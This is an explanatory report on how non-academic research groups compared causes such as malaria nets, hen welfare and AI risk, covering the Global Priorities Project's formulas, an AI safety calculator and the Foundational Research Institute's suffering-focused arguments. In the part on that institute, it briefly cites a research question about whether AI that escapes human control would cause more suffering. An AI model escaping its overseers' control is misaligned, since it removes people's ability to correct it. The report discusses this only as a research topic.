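# Research groups outside academia that compared causes, from the Global Priorities Project to Rethink Priorities

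## What does comparing causes involve, and which groups outside academia took it up?

Cause comparison, or cause prioritization, is research into how much good extra money or work does in one cause compared with another. A cause is a broad problem that money or work can address, such as malaria, factory farming or the risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2013 a handful of small organizations have specialized in this research. They come out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give away. Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge part of their income, has published a guide called *Global priorities research*, which divides the work into questions of value and questions of fact. Any comparison of causes needs answers to both. One question of value is how much the welfare of animals should count,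 and one question of fact is whether economic growth reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

### What a million dollars buys

Take a donor with $1 million who is choosing between malaria nets, a campaign against cages for hens, and lobbying on AI.

The estimate for nets is the firmest. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) reports a $276 million grant for insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell, a charity evaluator, expects to avert about 67,000 deaths. That is roughly $4,100 per death averted, so the donor's million would avert about 243. For the hens, The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* estimates that each dollar the charity spent between 2015 and 2024 on getting companies to drop eggs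 from caged hens spared about two hens from cages, or about two million hens per million dollars. For the AI option, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, from the campaign group ControlAI, estimates that $50 million a year would buy a 10% chance of a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Pro rata, a fiftieth of that budget would buy 0.2 percentage points of probability.

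The donor is therefore comparing deaths averted, hens spared from cages and a small reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe. The first two are equally good if averting one death is worth as much as sparing about 8,200 hens, and neither a malaria survey nor an audit of egg supplies can settle whether it is. That depends on what a hen can feel, how much better a barn is than a cage, and how much a hen's suffering matters next to a child's life. Converting the AI figure takes more steps, because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is without a ban, how far a ban would lower that likelihood, and whether people not yet born count among the victims.

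Economists usually use money as the common unit. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death, which implies that each person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. In most scenarios of his model, that justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. This answers how much a country should spend on its own safety, but it helps the donor less. Hens have no willingness to pay and a poor Congolese family has little, so the donor would still need a moral view on whether either fact should count against them.

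The evidence behind the three estimates is also very uneven. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* draws on a systematic review of net studies and a comparison of nearby households on either side of province borders, where only one side had recently received nets. The Humane League used its own records and decided not to publish the data. ControlAI admits in a footnote that its probabilities are "produced mostly by gut feeling". Converting the estimates to a shared unit would not make them equally trustworthy.

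Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, faces this choice in practice. It is paying $212 million of the nets grant. It made its first farm animal grants in 2016, when Bollard (2016) explained why it was putting $2.5 million into cage-free campaigns, and it also runs a large program on AI.

### The vocabulary

Donors need to know marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good done by the next dollar rather than the average good done by each dollar already spent. *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works across causes, warns that its much-quoted range does not estimate what an additional donation would achieve. Counting every net bought with GiveWell's grant would also overstate what the money achieves. The grant will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks only 46 million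 of the nets that reach households would have gone undistributed without it, partly because other funders would have bought some anyway. Each additional net therefore costs about $6, twice the figure found by dividing the grant by the number of nets it buys.

The next dollar usually does less than the last one because people fund the best opportunities first. The Humane League expects such diminishing returns because, in some parts of the world, the most willing companies have made progress and the most stubborn remain. ControlAI's figures also imply diminishing returns. If $50 million a year gives a 10% chance of a ban and $500 million gives about 30%, the first $50 million adds 0.2 percentage points per million dollars and the next $450 million adds about 0.04.

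Comparing a sure thing with a long shot calls for expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, therefore scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban on superintelligence would remove a 1% chance of AI killing all 8 billion people alive. The donor's 0.2 percentage points would then avert 0.002 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 160,000 deaths in expectation, compared with 243 for the nets. If both probabilities were 30 times smaller, the figure would drop below 180, behind the nets. I would not want to defend either pair of probabilities, and anyone who makes this comparison usually has the same problem.

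Several of the groups below work on large disasters, and three terms for these recur. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide, for instance from a pandemic, a nuclear war or AI. Open Philanthropy also used the phrase as the name of its whole portfolio in that area. An existential risk is a risk that humanity permanently loses its prospects. Many global catastrophes would not go that far, because humanity could recover from them, but a permanent world tyranny would, even if nobody died. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. The distinction matters for where money goes, because someone who cares most about s-risks may consider a future full of miserable beings worse than an empty one.

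A worldview is a set of moral and empirical assumptions under which a donor can score the options, and a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A donor might put a credence of 0.7 on a worldview in which only humans count and 0.3 on one in which a hen's suffering counts for a good deal. Helping hens would score higher under the second worldview than under the first, so the donor also needs a rule for deciding where to give given both credences.

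### Importance, tractability, neglectedness

The most widely used tool for ranking causes breaks the question into parts that are easier to estimate. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a wiki page on the movement's discussion site, credits the first version to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours published it. It consists of three ratios:

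- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply them, the percentage solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the cause's marginal cost-effectiveness.

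In an invented example, solving a disease completely would save a million years of healthy life, so each percentage point solved is worth 10,000 years. Raising spending by 1% would solve 0.05% of the problem. The world spends $10 million a year on the disease, so one extra dollar raises spending by 0.00001%. Multiplying the three ratios gives 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.005 years of healthy life per dollar, or $200 for each year of healthy life. If the world already spent $100 million a year and the other two ratios stayed the same, the cost would be $2,000.

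If V is the value of solving the whole problem, R is current spending and p(r) is the share of the problem solved at spending r, then an extra dollar does V × p′(R) of good, where p′ is the slope of p. The framework rewrites this as V × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R), where the term in square brackets is tractability. Tractability stays constant as spending grows only if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same further share of the problem. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues from the same assumption that tractability differs between most problems by a factor of no more than about 100. Neglectedness can differ by more. 80,000 Hours compares about $300 billion of yearly spending on global health with less than $100 million on factory farming, a gap of over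 a thousandfold.

The scores depend on how broadly a problem is defined. "Malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and 80,000 Hours admits that a motivated analyst could raise or lower a problem's score by redefining it. Low spending on a problem can also be misleading, since other people may have passed it over for good reasons.

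The more serious problem is in the first ratio. After the terms cancel, the result is good per dollar, but the donor still has no common unit for "good". 80,000 Hours offers a table of equivalents. One row equates a cut of 0.01% in the risk of extinction with 10 million years of healthy life, $1 trillion of extra world output a year, and $30 billion of extra income for the poorest 2 billion people. 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs across the columns "extremely uncertain" and says they depend on value judgments, including how to value non-humans. The framework is therefore most useful for comparing problems that can be measured in the same unit, such as two diseases. For a comparison between nets and hens, it organizes the disagreement but leaves the user to choose the conversion rate.

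### Causes first, or interventions directly

A donor can use such estimates in two ways. The first is to divide the money among causes and then look for the best option within each, which Rethink Priorities calls the two-step approach and describes as the movement's habit. The second is to compare interventions directly, such as a net distribution and a lobbying campaign, whatever cause they belong to. EA Forum's *Cause Prioritization* uses that term for both activities, which is part of why people misunderstand each other when they discuss it.

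In a made-up example, cause A has two programs that yield 10 and 8 units of good per dollar, cause B has two that yield 12 and 1, and each program can absorb $1 million. A donor with $2 million who ranks the causes by their averages (9 against 6.5) gives everything to A and gets 18 million units. A donor who compares all four programs directly funds the two that yield 12 and 10, and gets 22 million. Splitting the money evenly between the causes and then picking the better program in each also yields 22 million, so the loss comes from judging causes by their averages, not from choosing in two steps.

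Rethink Priorities makes roughly this complaint about actual practice. A donor's rough picture of a whole cause decides how much money each intervention within it receives, although interventions differ greatly in cost-effectiveness and risk of harm. The split between causes also becomes outdated as the best opportunities are funded. Rethink Priorities thinks the split depends a lot on chance, such as which research was available and where early members of the movement lived. However, a reader commenting on *Doing prioritization better*, an essay on the same theme, says that early GiveWell did compare causes, though perhaps hastily. It looked at other areas such as education, found the evidence lacking and settled on global poverty.

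Habit is not the only reason to use the two-step approach, however. Within one cause, researchers can use one metric and get to know the field, and there are far fewer causes than interventions to rank. Thinking about causes can also reveal a whole area that a list of familiar projects would omit. The direct approach requires cost-effectiveness estimates within each cause, conversion rates between causes, and a way to act under moral uncertainty, all at once. The difference between the two approaches is also a matter of degree because, as another reader pointed out, causes become interventions if they are divided finely enough.

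### Who took it up

Economists might seem the natural people for this job. Cotton-Barratt thought so in March 2014, according to Grace, in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*, but he also thought that they rarely went on to rank causes and that academic incentives steered researchers elsewhere. He admired the Copenhagen Consensus Centre, which collects economists' cost-benefit rankings of global policies, while finding its methods weak on speculative work. The groups in this report tried to fill that gap, each for a different audience:

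- 2011: GiveWell starts GiveWell Labs to look beyond its proven health charities. The project becomes Open Philanthropy and, in 2025, Coefficient Giving. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and its researchers write first of all for colleagues who make grants.
- 2013: Brian Tomasik and others found the Foundational Research Institute, which private donors support and which addresses people who want above all to reduce suffering. It has gone by the name Center on Long-Term Risk since 2020.
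- By early 2014: Cotton-Barratt and Niel Bowerman are running the Global Priorities Project, which writes for policymakers and philanthropists. It has about one and a half full-time people and, for want of money, cannot hire another.
- 2015: David Goldberg and colleagues launch Founders Pledge in London. Its audience is entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of what they earn when they sell their companies, and donations cover its costs.
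- 2018: Joey Savoie and Karolina Sarek found Charity Entrepreneurship, now Ambitious Impact, with money from philanthropic donors. It looks for ideas for new charities and recruits people to start them.
- 2018: Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford found Rethink Priorities. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and it does commissioned research for GiveWell and Coefficient Giving.
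- May 2026: Rethink Priorities (2026) opens the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donors' money and divides it among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. It has since made its first distribution.

In the early years, these groups were only loosely outside academia. Some of the people who did the Global Priorities Project's work were employed by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford whose staff also helped 80,000 Hours develop the three-factor framework. The university had its own counterpart, the Global Priorities Institute, from 2018 until the end of July 2025, where philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on the underlying questions. The Global Priorities Project differed from it more in its intended readers than in its staff. Cotton-Barratt had some access to moderately senior people in government, and he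 wanted methods that they and philanthropists could use.

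## How did the Global Priorities Project value work on problems of unknown difficulty?

The Future of Humanity Institute describes the Global Priorities Project as a joint project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training, was the project's Director of Research, according to CSaP, a science and policy center at Cambridge.

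He told Grace in March 2014 that the staff would split their time fairly evenly between concrete questions and methods, perhaps favoring methods. They had already cut back on policy work because other experiments seemed worth trying. He liked numbers but worried that people trust them too much, and he thought that for very long-run effects the best quantified models might still be worse than verbal arguments. He wanted someone to write up the argument that improvements in human welfare compound over time, while improvements in animal welfare do not seem to, which bears directly on the comparison between bed nets and hen welfare.

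The Global Priorities Project's main research was on how to value work on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. The staff needed a way to do this while drafting a report on dangerous new technologies.

### The rule and its derivation

Cotton-Barratt was interested in one-off problems, such as building a working fusion reactor or machine superintelligence. The first solution to such a problem may take enormous effort, while the second is trivial, so there is no track record to learn from. An analyst can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop, hard as that is to do, but nobody can estimate the cost of fusion or superintelligence to within a factor of ten.

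His model gives each problem a threshold, D. Spending D solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of D might reasonably think it as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $20 million and $40 million. This is a log-uniform distribution, which gives each doubling of D the same probability.

Suppose D lies between x and y. The chance that total spending of z is enough to solve the problem is the share of the logarithmic scale that z covers:

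ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Now suppose funders have spent z and the problem remains unsolved. D must be larger than z, so we discard everything below z and spread the probability over the range from z to y. The chance of success by some larger total t becomes ln(t/z) ÷ ln(y/z). The slope of this curve at t = z is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)), which is the chance that the next dollar solves the problem. This still assumes that spending y would certainly be enough. If there is only a probability p of success by then, the whole curve shrinks by that factor:

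**chance of success from the next dollar = p ÷ (z × ln(y/z))**

Take a problem on which the world has spent $10 million, with a 50% chance of a solution by the time the total reaches $100 million. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so an extra $1 million buys a chance of 0.5 × 1 ÷ (10 × 2.3), or about 2.2%. (The chance per dollar falls slightly as the million goes out, and the exact figure is 2.1%.)

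The rule favors neglected problems because z is in the denominator. If the world had already spent $100 million and the 50% point were $1 billion, the same million would buy about a 0.2% chance of success. Remaining difficulty matters much less, because it enters only through a logarithm. Raising the 50% point in the first example a hundredfold, from $100 million to $10 billion, lowers the chance only from 2.2% to 0.7%. Cotton-Barratt thought this fortunate, since guesses about difficulty are the least reliable part of the estimate. He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, so when his formula turned out to have much the same three parts, he took that as some evidence that the framework is robust.

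### Where the rule breaks

The formula gives absurd answers for problems nobody has worked on. Suppose the world had spent one dollar on a problem and had a 50% chance of solving it by the time spending reached $100 million. The formula implies that a second dollar would have about a 2% chance of solving it. The distribution needs a lower limit, the level of spending at which success first becomes plausible, and the formula does not apply below it.

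Cotton-Barratt gives two more cases. A task may include a tedious, predictable part that costs 1,000 units, so D is at least 1,000 and may well be just above it. Or a slow method may be sure to work at a cost of 100,000, though a shortcut might solve the problem for less. Probability is then concentrated at 100,000, and money spent near that point achieves more than the rule predicts. The model does not apply to some other problems. A perpetual motion machine is probably impossible, which makes p tiny, and the next few million dollars clearly could not send people to other stars.

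The preference for neglected problems holds if D follows a Pareto distribution, a common model for quantities with no natural scale, as well as a log-uniform one. Under a Pareto distribution, the next dollar's chance of success is α ÷ z, where the constant α describes how thick the tail is. The threshold suits a mathematical proof, which is worth little until it is complete, but it is harder to defend for some of the other uses Cotton-Barratt had in mind. He thought the model might also cover political lobbying, but a campaign that fails to get its law may still get a weaker one.

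### What an extra dollar of research is worth

Cotton-Barratt valued an extra dollar of research by how much sooner it would bring a solution, because research that nobody funds today usually happens later. If the world spends R dollars a year on a problem, one more dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. If a solution is worth B a year, the gain is B/R, provided that a solution comes at all.

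To allow for that, he assumed that funding grows at a steady rate f and that other funders do not react to the donation. The chance of success in any one year is then constant, at about p × f ÷ ln(y/z). The gain from bringing the solution forward shrinks over the years because R keeps growing. When we add up the years, f cancels:

**value of the next dollar = B × p ÷ (R × ln(y/z))**

He tried the method on nuclear fusion. He put annual spending at $5 billion and the benefit at $1 trillion a year, with a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each extra dollar returns 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22. He concluded that the world may be underinvesting in fusion and that someone should redo the calculation with better numbers. The $1 trillion estimate is the main concern, since the result is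 proportional to it. But on his other figures, an extra dollar would pay for itself as long as fusion was worth more than about $46 billion a year.

Whole research fields contain many problems of different difficulty. Cotton-Barratt argued that returns in these fields should also be roughly logarithmic, so that if spending grows exponentially, results arrive at a steady pace. New drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, since they have come at a roughly constant rate while spending has grown exponentially, although he granted that there may be other reasons for this. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, then each 3% of extra resources buys about 0.6 months. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, an overview of the series, mentions a fuller estimate for medical research that the project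 produced with Giving What We Can.

He expected returns to be higher than under this law at the start of a field's life and lower at the end. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. AI safety was a young field in 2015, so logarithmic returns may have understated what an extra researcher could add.

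### Early or late AI

A Global Priorities Project abstract hosted by the Future of Life Institute proposes a model of what extra resources achieve in AI safety, given uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) worked out a simple version, comparing safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out. He wrote that almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely, but he argued that this did not settle which scenario the work should target.

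If AI comes early, only the people already around can work on its safety, whereas many more people will have decades to work on it if AI comes late. With logarithmic returns, a unit of work is worth less the more work the problem will receive before the deadline, so a unit aimed at early AI can do more good even though early AI is less likely. People also have a better idea of what will be useful in the near future.

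He collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for the ratios his models needed:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to early AI ÷ its relevance to late AI | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work on late AI before it arrives ÷ same for early AI | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far on late AI ÷ same for early AI | 3 | 1 to 10 |

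His first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Under that assumption, multiplying the first three ratios (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) makes early-AI work about 3.3 times as valuable as late-AI work.

In his second model, he takes the other extreme and assumes that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total work done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done, regardless of the date of arrival. The ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

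Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. He concluded that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude and, with less confidence, that the field should do more to prepare for early AI. That preparation favors direct attempts at the technical problem, such as how to give a machine the right values, even if researchers have to guess what the machine will look like. Recruiting people and building up the field can take decades to produce results, so they are better suited to preparing for late AI. He wanted the field to do both, and suspected that people avoid preparing for early AI because they may look foolish if it does not arrive when expected.

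The guesses vary so much that they support only a loose conclusion. In the first model, the lowest guesses together give a ratio of 0.12 and the highest give 153. The result is also sensitive to the chance of early AI. With the other guesses held at their medians, both models favor early-AI work for anyone who thinks early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. At least one of the eight people who estimated this relative likelihood thought early arrival was more likely than late arrival.

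Cotton-Barratt compared only different kinds of work on existential risk, because he had no good way to weigh that risk against ordinary benefits. His comparison therefore doesn't show whether a donor should fund AI safety or malaria nets.

### The 2015 calculator

The project came closer to that question with an interactive tool on its website. *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, the post that launched it, credits most of the reasoning to Cotton-Barratt. The user supplies three inputs:

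- the total existential risk from highly capable AI, given all the safety work that people will do
- the size of the safety research community by the time risky systems arrive
- the percentage of bad scenarios that doubling that community's work would avert

The result is the probability that one more person joining the field averts an existential catastrophe. It is roughly the risk of catastrophe, times the share of that risk that doubling the community would avert, divided by the size of the community. With invented inputs of a 10% risk, a 10% share and 10,000 researchers, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million.

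The post offers a yardstick for judging the output. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future. If a career in AI safety has much less than a one in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe, there are probably better uses for one person's share of that influence. This is a very low bar. A user who puts the risk at 0.1%, thinks that a doubling would avert 1% of it and expects 100,000 researchers still gets a chance of exactly one in 10 billion. The yardstick also assumes that everyone has an equal share of influence, although a well-funded researcher in a rich country surely has more than most people.

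One reader complained that he had exchanged one confusing question for two. The reply was that the smaller questions are still easier to have intuitions about. That seems fair, though the post claims accuracy only to within a few orders of magnitude. Another reader objected that early work is worth more per person than the tool allows, and was told that this probably changes the result by less than a factor of ten.

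The tool gives a figure per researcher, but a donor needs one per dollar. A reply in *Quant model for AI safety donations*, a forum thread, suggests dividing by the cost of a researcher, and cites an estimate of $1.8 million for a career at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. The donor's $1 million would then pay for a little over half a career, which lowers the risk by about 0.56 in a million on the invented inputs above. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the gift averts about 4,400 deaths in expectation, compared with 243 for nets. Nets would come out ahead if two of the three inputs were each too favourable to the gift by a factor of ten, and nobody knows any of the three that precisely.

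The tool does not seem to have stayed in use. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania describes building a new calculator with an AI model's help, after finding only one earlier attempt, by someone else. The student estimated that one more safety researcher does as much good each year as $5 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. When a commenter asked about one of the inputs, a figure of 0.75%, the student could not say where it had come from. Another commenter thought the corrected figure made AI safety work look even better.

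### Advice to governments

In September 2014, the project published its first major policy brief, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, with the Future of Humanity Institute and two other university research groups. The brief covers synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. Its seven authors include Cotton-Barratt, Bowerman and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. It cites surveys in which leading AI researchers gave a 10% chance that AI able to do most human jobs would arrive within two decades, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050, and a 7% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

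The authors also estimated what it would be worth to insure against technological catastrophe:

1. World output of $70 trillion a year, with a 3% discount rate and no growth, has a present value of more than $2,000 trillion.
2. Participants at a 2008 conference on global risks put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century at over 10%, or about 0.1% a year.
3. If a catastrophe destroys a tenth of the value of civilization, the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = $0.2 trillion, or $200 billion a year.

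This measures the size of the problem but does not estimate what the next dollar would achieve, which Cotton-Barratt's own formulas addressed. The 10% figure also came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on global risks.

The authors proposed an independent review modeled on the British government's Stern Review of climate change, a channel for scientists to report safety concerns anonymously, compulsory insurance for dangerous research, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Their only proposal specific to AI was to subsidize safe virtual environments where developers would build and test new systems.

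*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), published by the Global Challenges Foundation, set out how the various risks relate to one another and who should act on them. Gizmodo summarized its definition of a global catastrophe as an event that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. BioEdge lists natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as the report's most serious and likely threats over the following five years, and quotes a warning that AI could cause "massive disruption" in the longer run. COVID-19 arrived within those five years, though it killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Sebastian Farquhar, who was the project's director by 2016, told IBTimes UK that the world needed to build a community around such risks and that leaders could manage them only by cooperating.

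According to Gizmodo, the report ranked the threats by probability and put AI below nuclear war and pandemics. Such a ranking is a poor guide to where extra work does the most good. Cotton-Barratt had made this argument about early AI a year before.

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), with the subtitle "Diplomacy and Governance", had money from Finland's foreign ministry. Workshops in Oxford and Helsinki produced more than 100 proposals, and over 50 researchers and policymakers helped the authors choose three:

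- **Geoengineering research:** develop international norms for it, because their absence may be holding back safe research on ways to cool the planet.
- **Engineered pandemics:** plan and rehearse internationally for pathogens worse than any in nature, since existing plans covered modest outbreaks and were mostly national.
- **Existential risk in general:** build international attention and support. Options included formal declarations, political representation for future generations and a UN office for reducing existential risk.

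The overview of leading risks had a separate entry for AI, but none of the three recommendations was specific to AI. Each recommendation came with a discussion of its likely impact and how easy progress would be. This approach was closer to structured expert judgment than to the cost-effectiveness formulas of 2014.

Governments listened to some of these people, but there is little evidence that they acted on the advice. Britain's Government Chief Scientific Adviser included Beckstead and Ord's chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), in his annual report. Both had worked on the 2014 brief, and their chapter discussed AI, but the report carries a disclaimer that its contents are not government policy. Cotton-Barratt gave written and oral evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in spring 2016, and the committee referred to his evidence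 in its October report on robotics and AI, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. A citation by a backbench committee does not commit ministers to anything. Finland's funding for the 2017 report shows interest in the subject more than agreement with the recommendations.

The 2017 report seems to have been the project's last major publication, and there appears to be no public account of why the work stopped.

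## What did the Foundational Research Institute put first, given its aim of reducing suffering?

Researchers at the Foundational Research Institute put AI first, because it could spread or prevent suffering on an enormous scale. They doubted that keeping humanity alive would reduce suffering, whereas the Global Priorities Project's calculator counted every averted existential catastrophe as a gain.

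### From volunteer project to the Center on Long-Term Risk

Brian Tomasik had been writing about suffering for years before he co-founded the institute. He studied computer science and worked at Microsoft until 2013, and his website, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, has more than 130 articles. In one from 2006, he argued that activists should consider earning a lot of money to give away. According to the EA Forum, he perhaps did more than anyone else to establish the field of wild animal welfare.

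The institute began in July 2013 with no budget, and volunteers did all the work that year. Its expenses in 2014 were $28,422, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. For years it was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that also worked on global health and farm animals and raised money from professional poker players. The foundation renamed it the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. In its announcement, *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), staff called the old name grandiose for such a small group. They also left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity. The Center has been an independent British charity since the end of 2021.

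In *Our Mission*, an early statement of the institute's aims, Lukas Gloor wrote that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering such as torture. He added that the staff also valued happiness and people's life goals. If they ever became confident that more study would not change their conclusions, they would stop research and spend the remaining money acting on those conclusions, but the Center is still mainly a research group.

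*Open Research Questions*, an old list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, ranked the topics its staff wanted to see worked on. The top question, scored 10 out of 10 for priority, was whether AI under human control would cause more or less suffering than AI that had escaped it. Suffering-focused ethics, meaning moral views that give special importance to preventing suffering, scored 8, and scenarios for how advanced AI might arrive scored 6. Wild animals appeared further down without a score.

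### Chains of side effects

The institute published few cost-effectiveness estimates. Its researchers mostly wrote conceptual essays that followed the effects of an action as far as they could. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, explained why. In 2005 he had told a friend that safer seat belts are good because they prevent injuries, and that the unknown effects probably cancel out. Eight years later he imagined arguing with his younger self:

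1. The people whom seat belts save go on to eat meat, over a thousand chickens each in a lifetime and many more fish. Seat belts now look harmful.
2. Safer cars lead to more driving and more parking lots, and wild animals that would have had short, painful lives on that land never exist. Seat belts look good again.
3. More driving warms the climate, which may destabilize politics and make the far future less cooperative. They look harmful.
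4. People who see fewer early deaths may feel less threatened and think further ahead. They look good.

Each step reverses the verdict, so the answer depends on where one stops. Tomasik applied this to malaria prevention too. A careful count of deaths averted, like GiveWell's for bed nets, does not establish that nets do good on balance. Buhler (2025) restates the premise in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* as a refusal to assume that unknown effects cancel out.

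Tomasik recommended looking for actions that seem good across many scenarios. His candidates were international cooperation, democracy, institutions that help opponents compromise, and philosophical reflection. He left out economic growth and technology in general, because people who weigh happiness and suffering differently all have doubts about whether faster technological progress is good. He argued that an altruist in 1800 knew almost none of the science needed to pick the right specific project for later centuries, but might have guessed that peace and wisdom would help.

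He answered the objection that this is mere risk aversion by arguing that many concrete actions are about as likely to do harm as good. Their expected value is then close to zero, so even someone who wants to maximize expected value should prefer the robust option.

This reasoning also implies smaller differences between charities, because a charity with an astronomically important goal has less of an advantage if every project affects the far future through its side effects. Tomasik suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times in expected marginal cost-effectiveness, and by less than about 5 times within a field. In 2008, he asked staff at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about their work, and they described mathematics and philosophy much like the work of other clever people. He first concluded that the staff's work mattered less than they claimed,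 but later decided that the other people's work mattered more than he had thought.

### Why preventing extinction did not come first

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor 2018) is the institute's fullest argument for its ranking of causes. A view is downside-focused if, given the facts, acting on it mainly means making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly means making very good futures more likely. Someone who thinks that preventing extreme suffering is 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness would count as downside-focused. Most people who see little value in adding happy people to the world, or who give strong priority to the worst off, would also count.

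Gloor argues that, as far as anyone knows, all the suffering in the observable universe is on one planet, and that a civilization that spread through space could multiply it enormously. He asks the reader to imagine a 10% chance that life on Earth continues much as it is and a 10% chance that space colonization goes terribly wrong. Suppose the first future holds one unit of suffering and the second holds a million, which is an invented figure. Turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would remove 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units of expected suffering. Lowering the chance of the terrible future by one percentage point would remove 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units, or 100,000 times as much.

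This makes preventing the worst futures more urgent than creating excellent ones, but it does not show what to think about extinction. If humanity died out, it could not carry suffering into space. It also could not relieve existing suffering elsewhere, but Gloor thinks this loss is probably small because the universe looks empty. On a downside-focused view, humanity's survival therefore creates more risks than it removes.

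But most catastrophes would not end humanity. After talking to researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, Gloor guessed that a disaster from biotechnology or nuclear war would have about an 80 to 93% chance of only delaying space colonization. Even a delay of thousands of years hardly matters on a cosmic timescale. It matters more whether the civilization that rebuilds would treat sentient beings better or worse than ours.

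Let r be the chance that civilization recovers from a catastrophe and colonizes space, S the expected suffering if our present civilization colonizes space, and S′ the expected suffering if a rebuilt one does. If we assume for simplicity that a civilization spared the catastrophe is certain to colonize space, preventing the catastrophe changes expected suffering from r × S′ to S. This reduces expected suffering only if S′ is greater than S ÷ r. With r at 0.93, the rebuilt civilization's future would need to contain at least 8% more suffering than ours, and with r at 0.8, at least 25% more.

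Gloor thought a rebuilt civilization would more likely than not be worse, since collapse might leave it with harsher values or more hostile politics. On a purely downside-focused view, he tentatively judged the difference too small to make preventing these catastrophes promising, and thought prevention might do harm. But nobody can tell whether a rebuilt civilization would cause 5% or 30% more suffering. The figures support his claim that such work is not clearly good, but give little support to the stronger claim that it does harm.

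Improving the quality of the long-run future avoids most of this problem. If humanity spreads into space with better values and institutions, there will be less suffering, and the outcome will also be better for people who care about happiness. Gloor therefore ranked this work above preventing extinction. He thought AI offered the most influence over the future's quality, because a superintelligent system might keep its goals stable for millions of years.

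### AI as a cause and a cure

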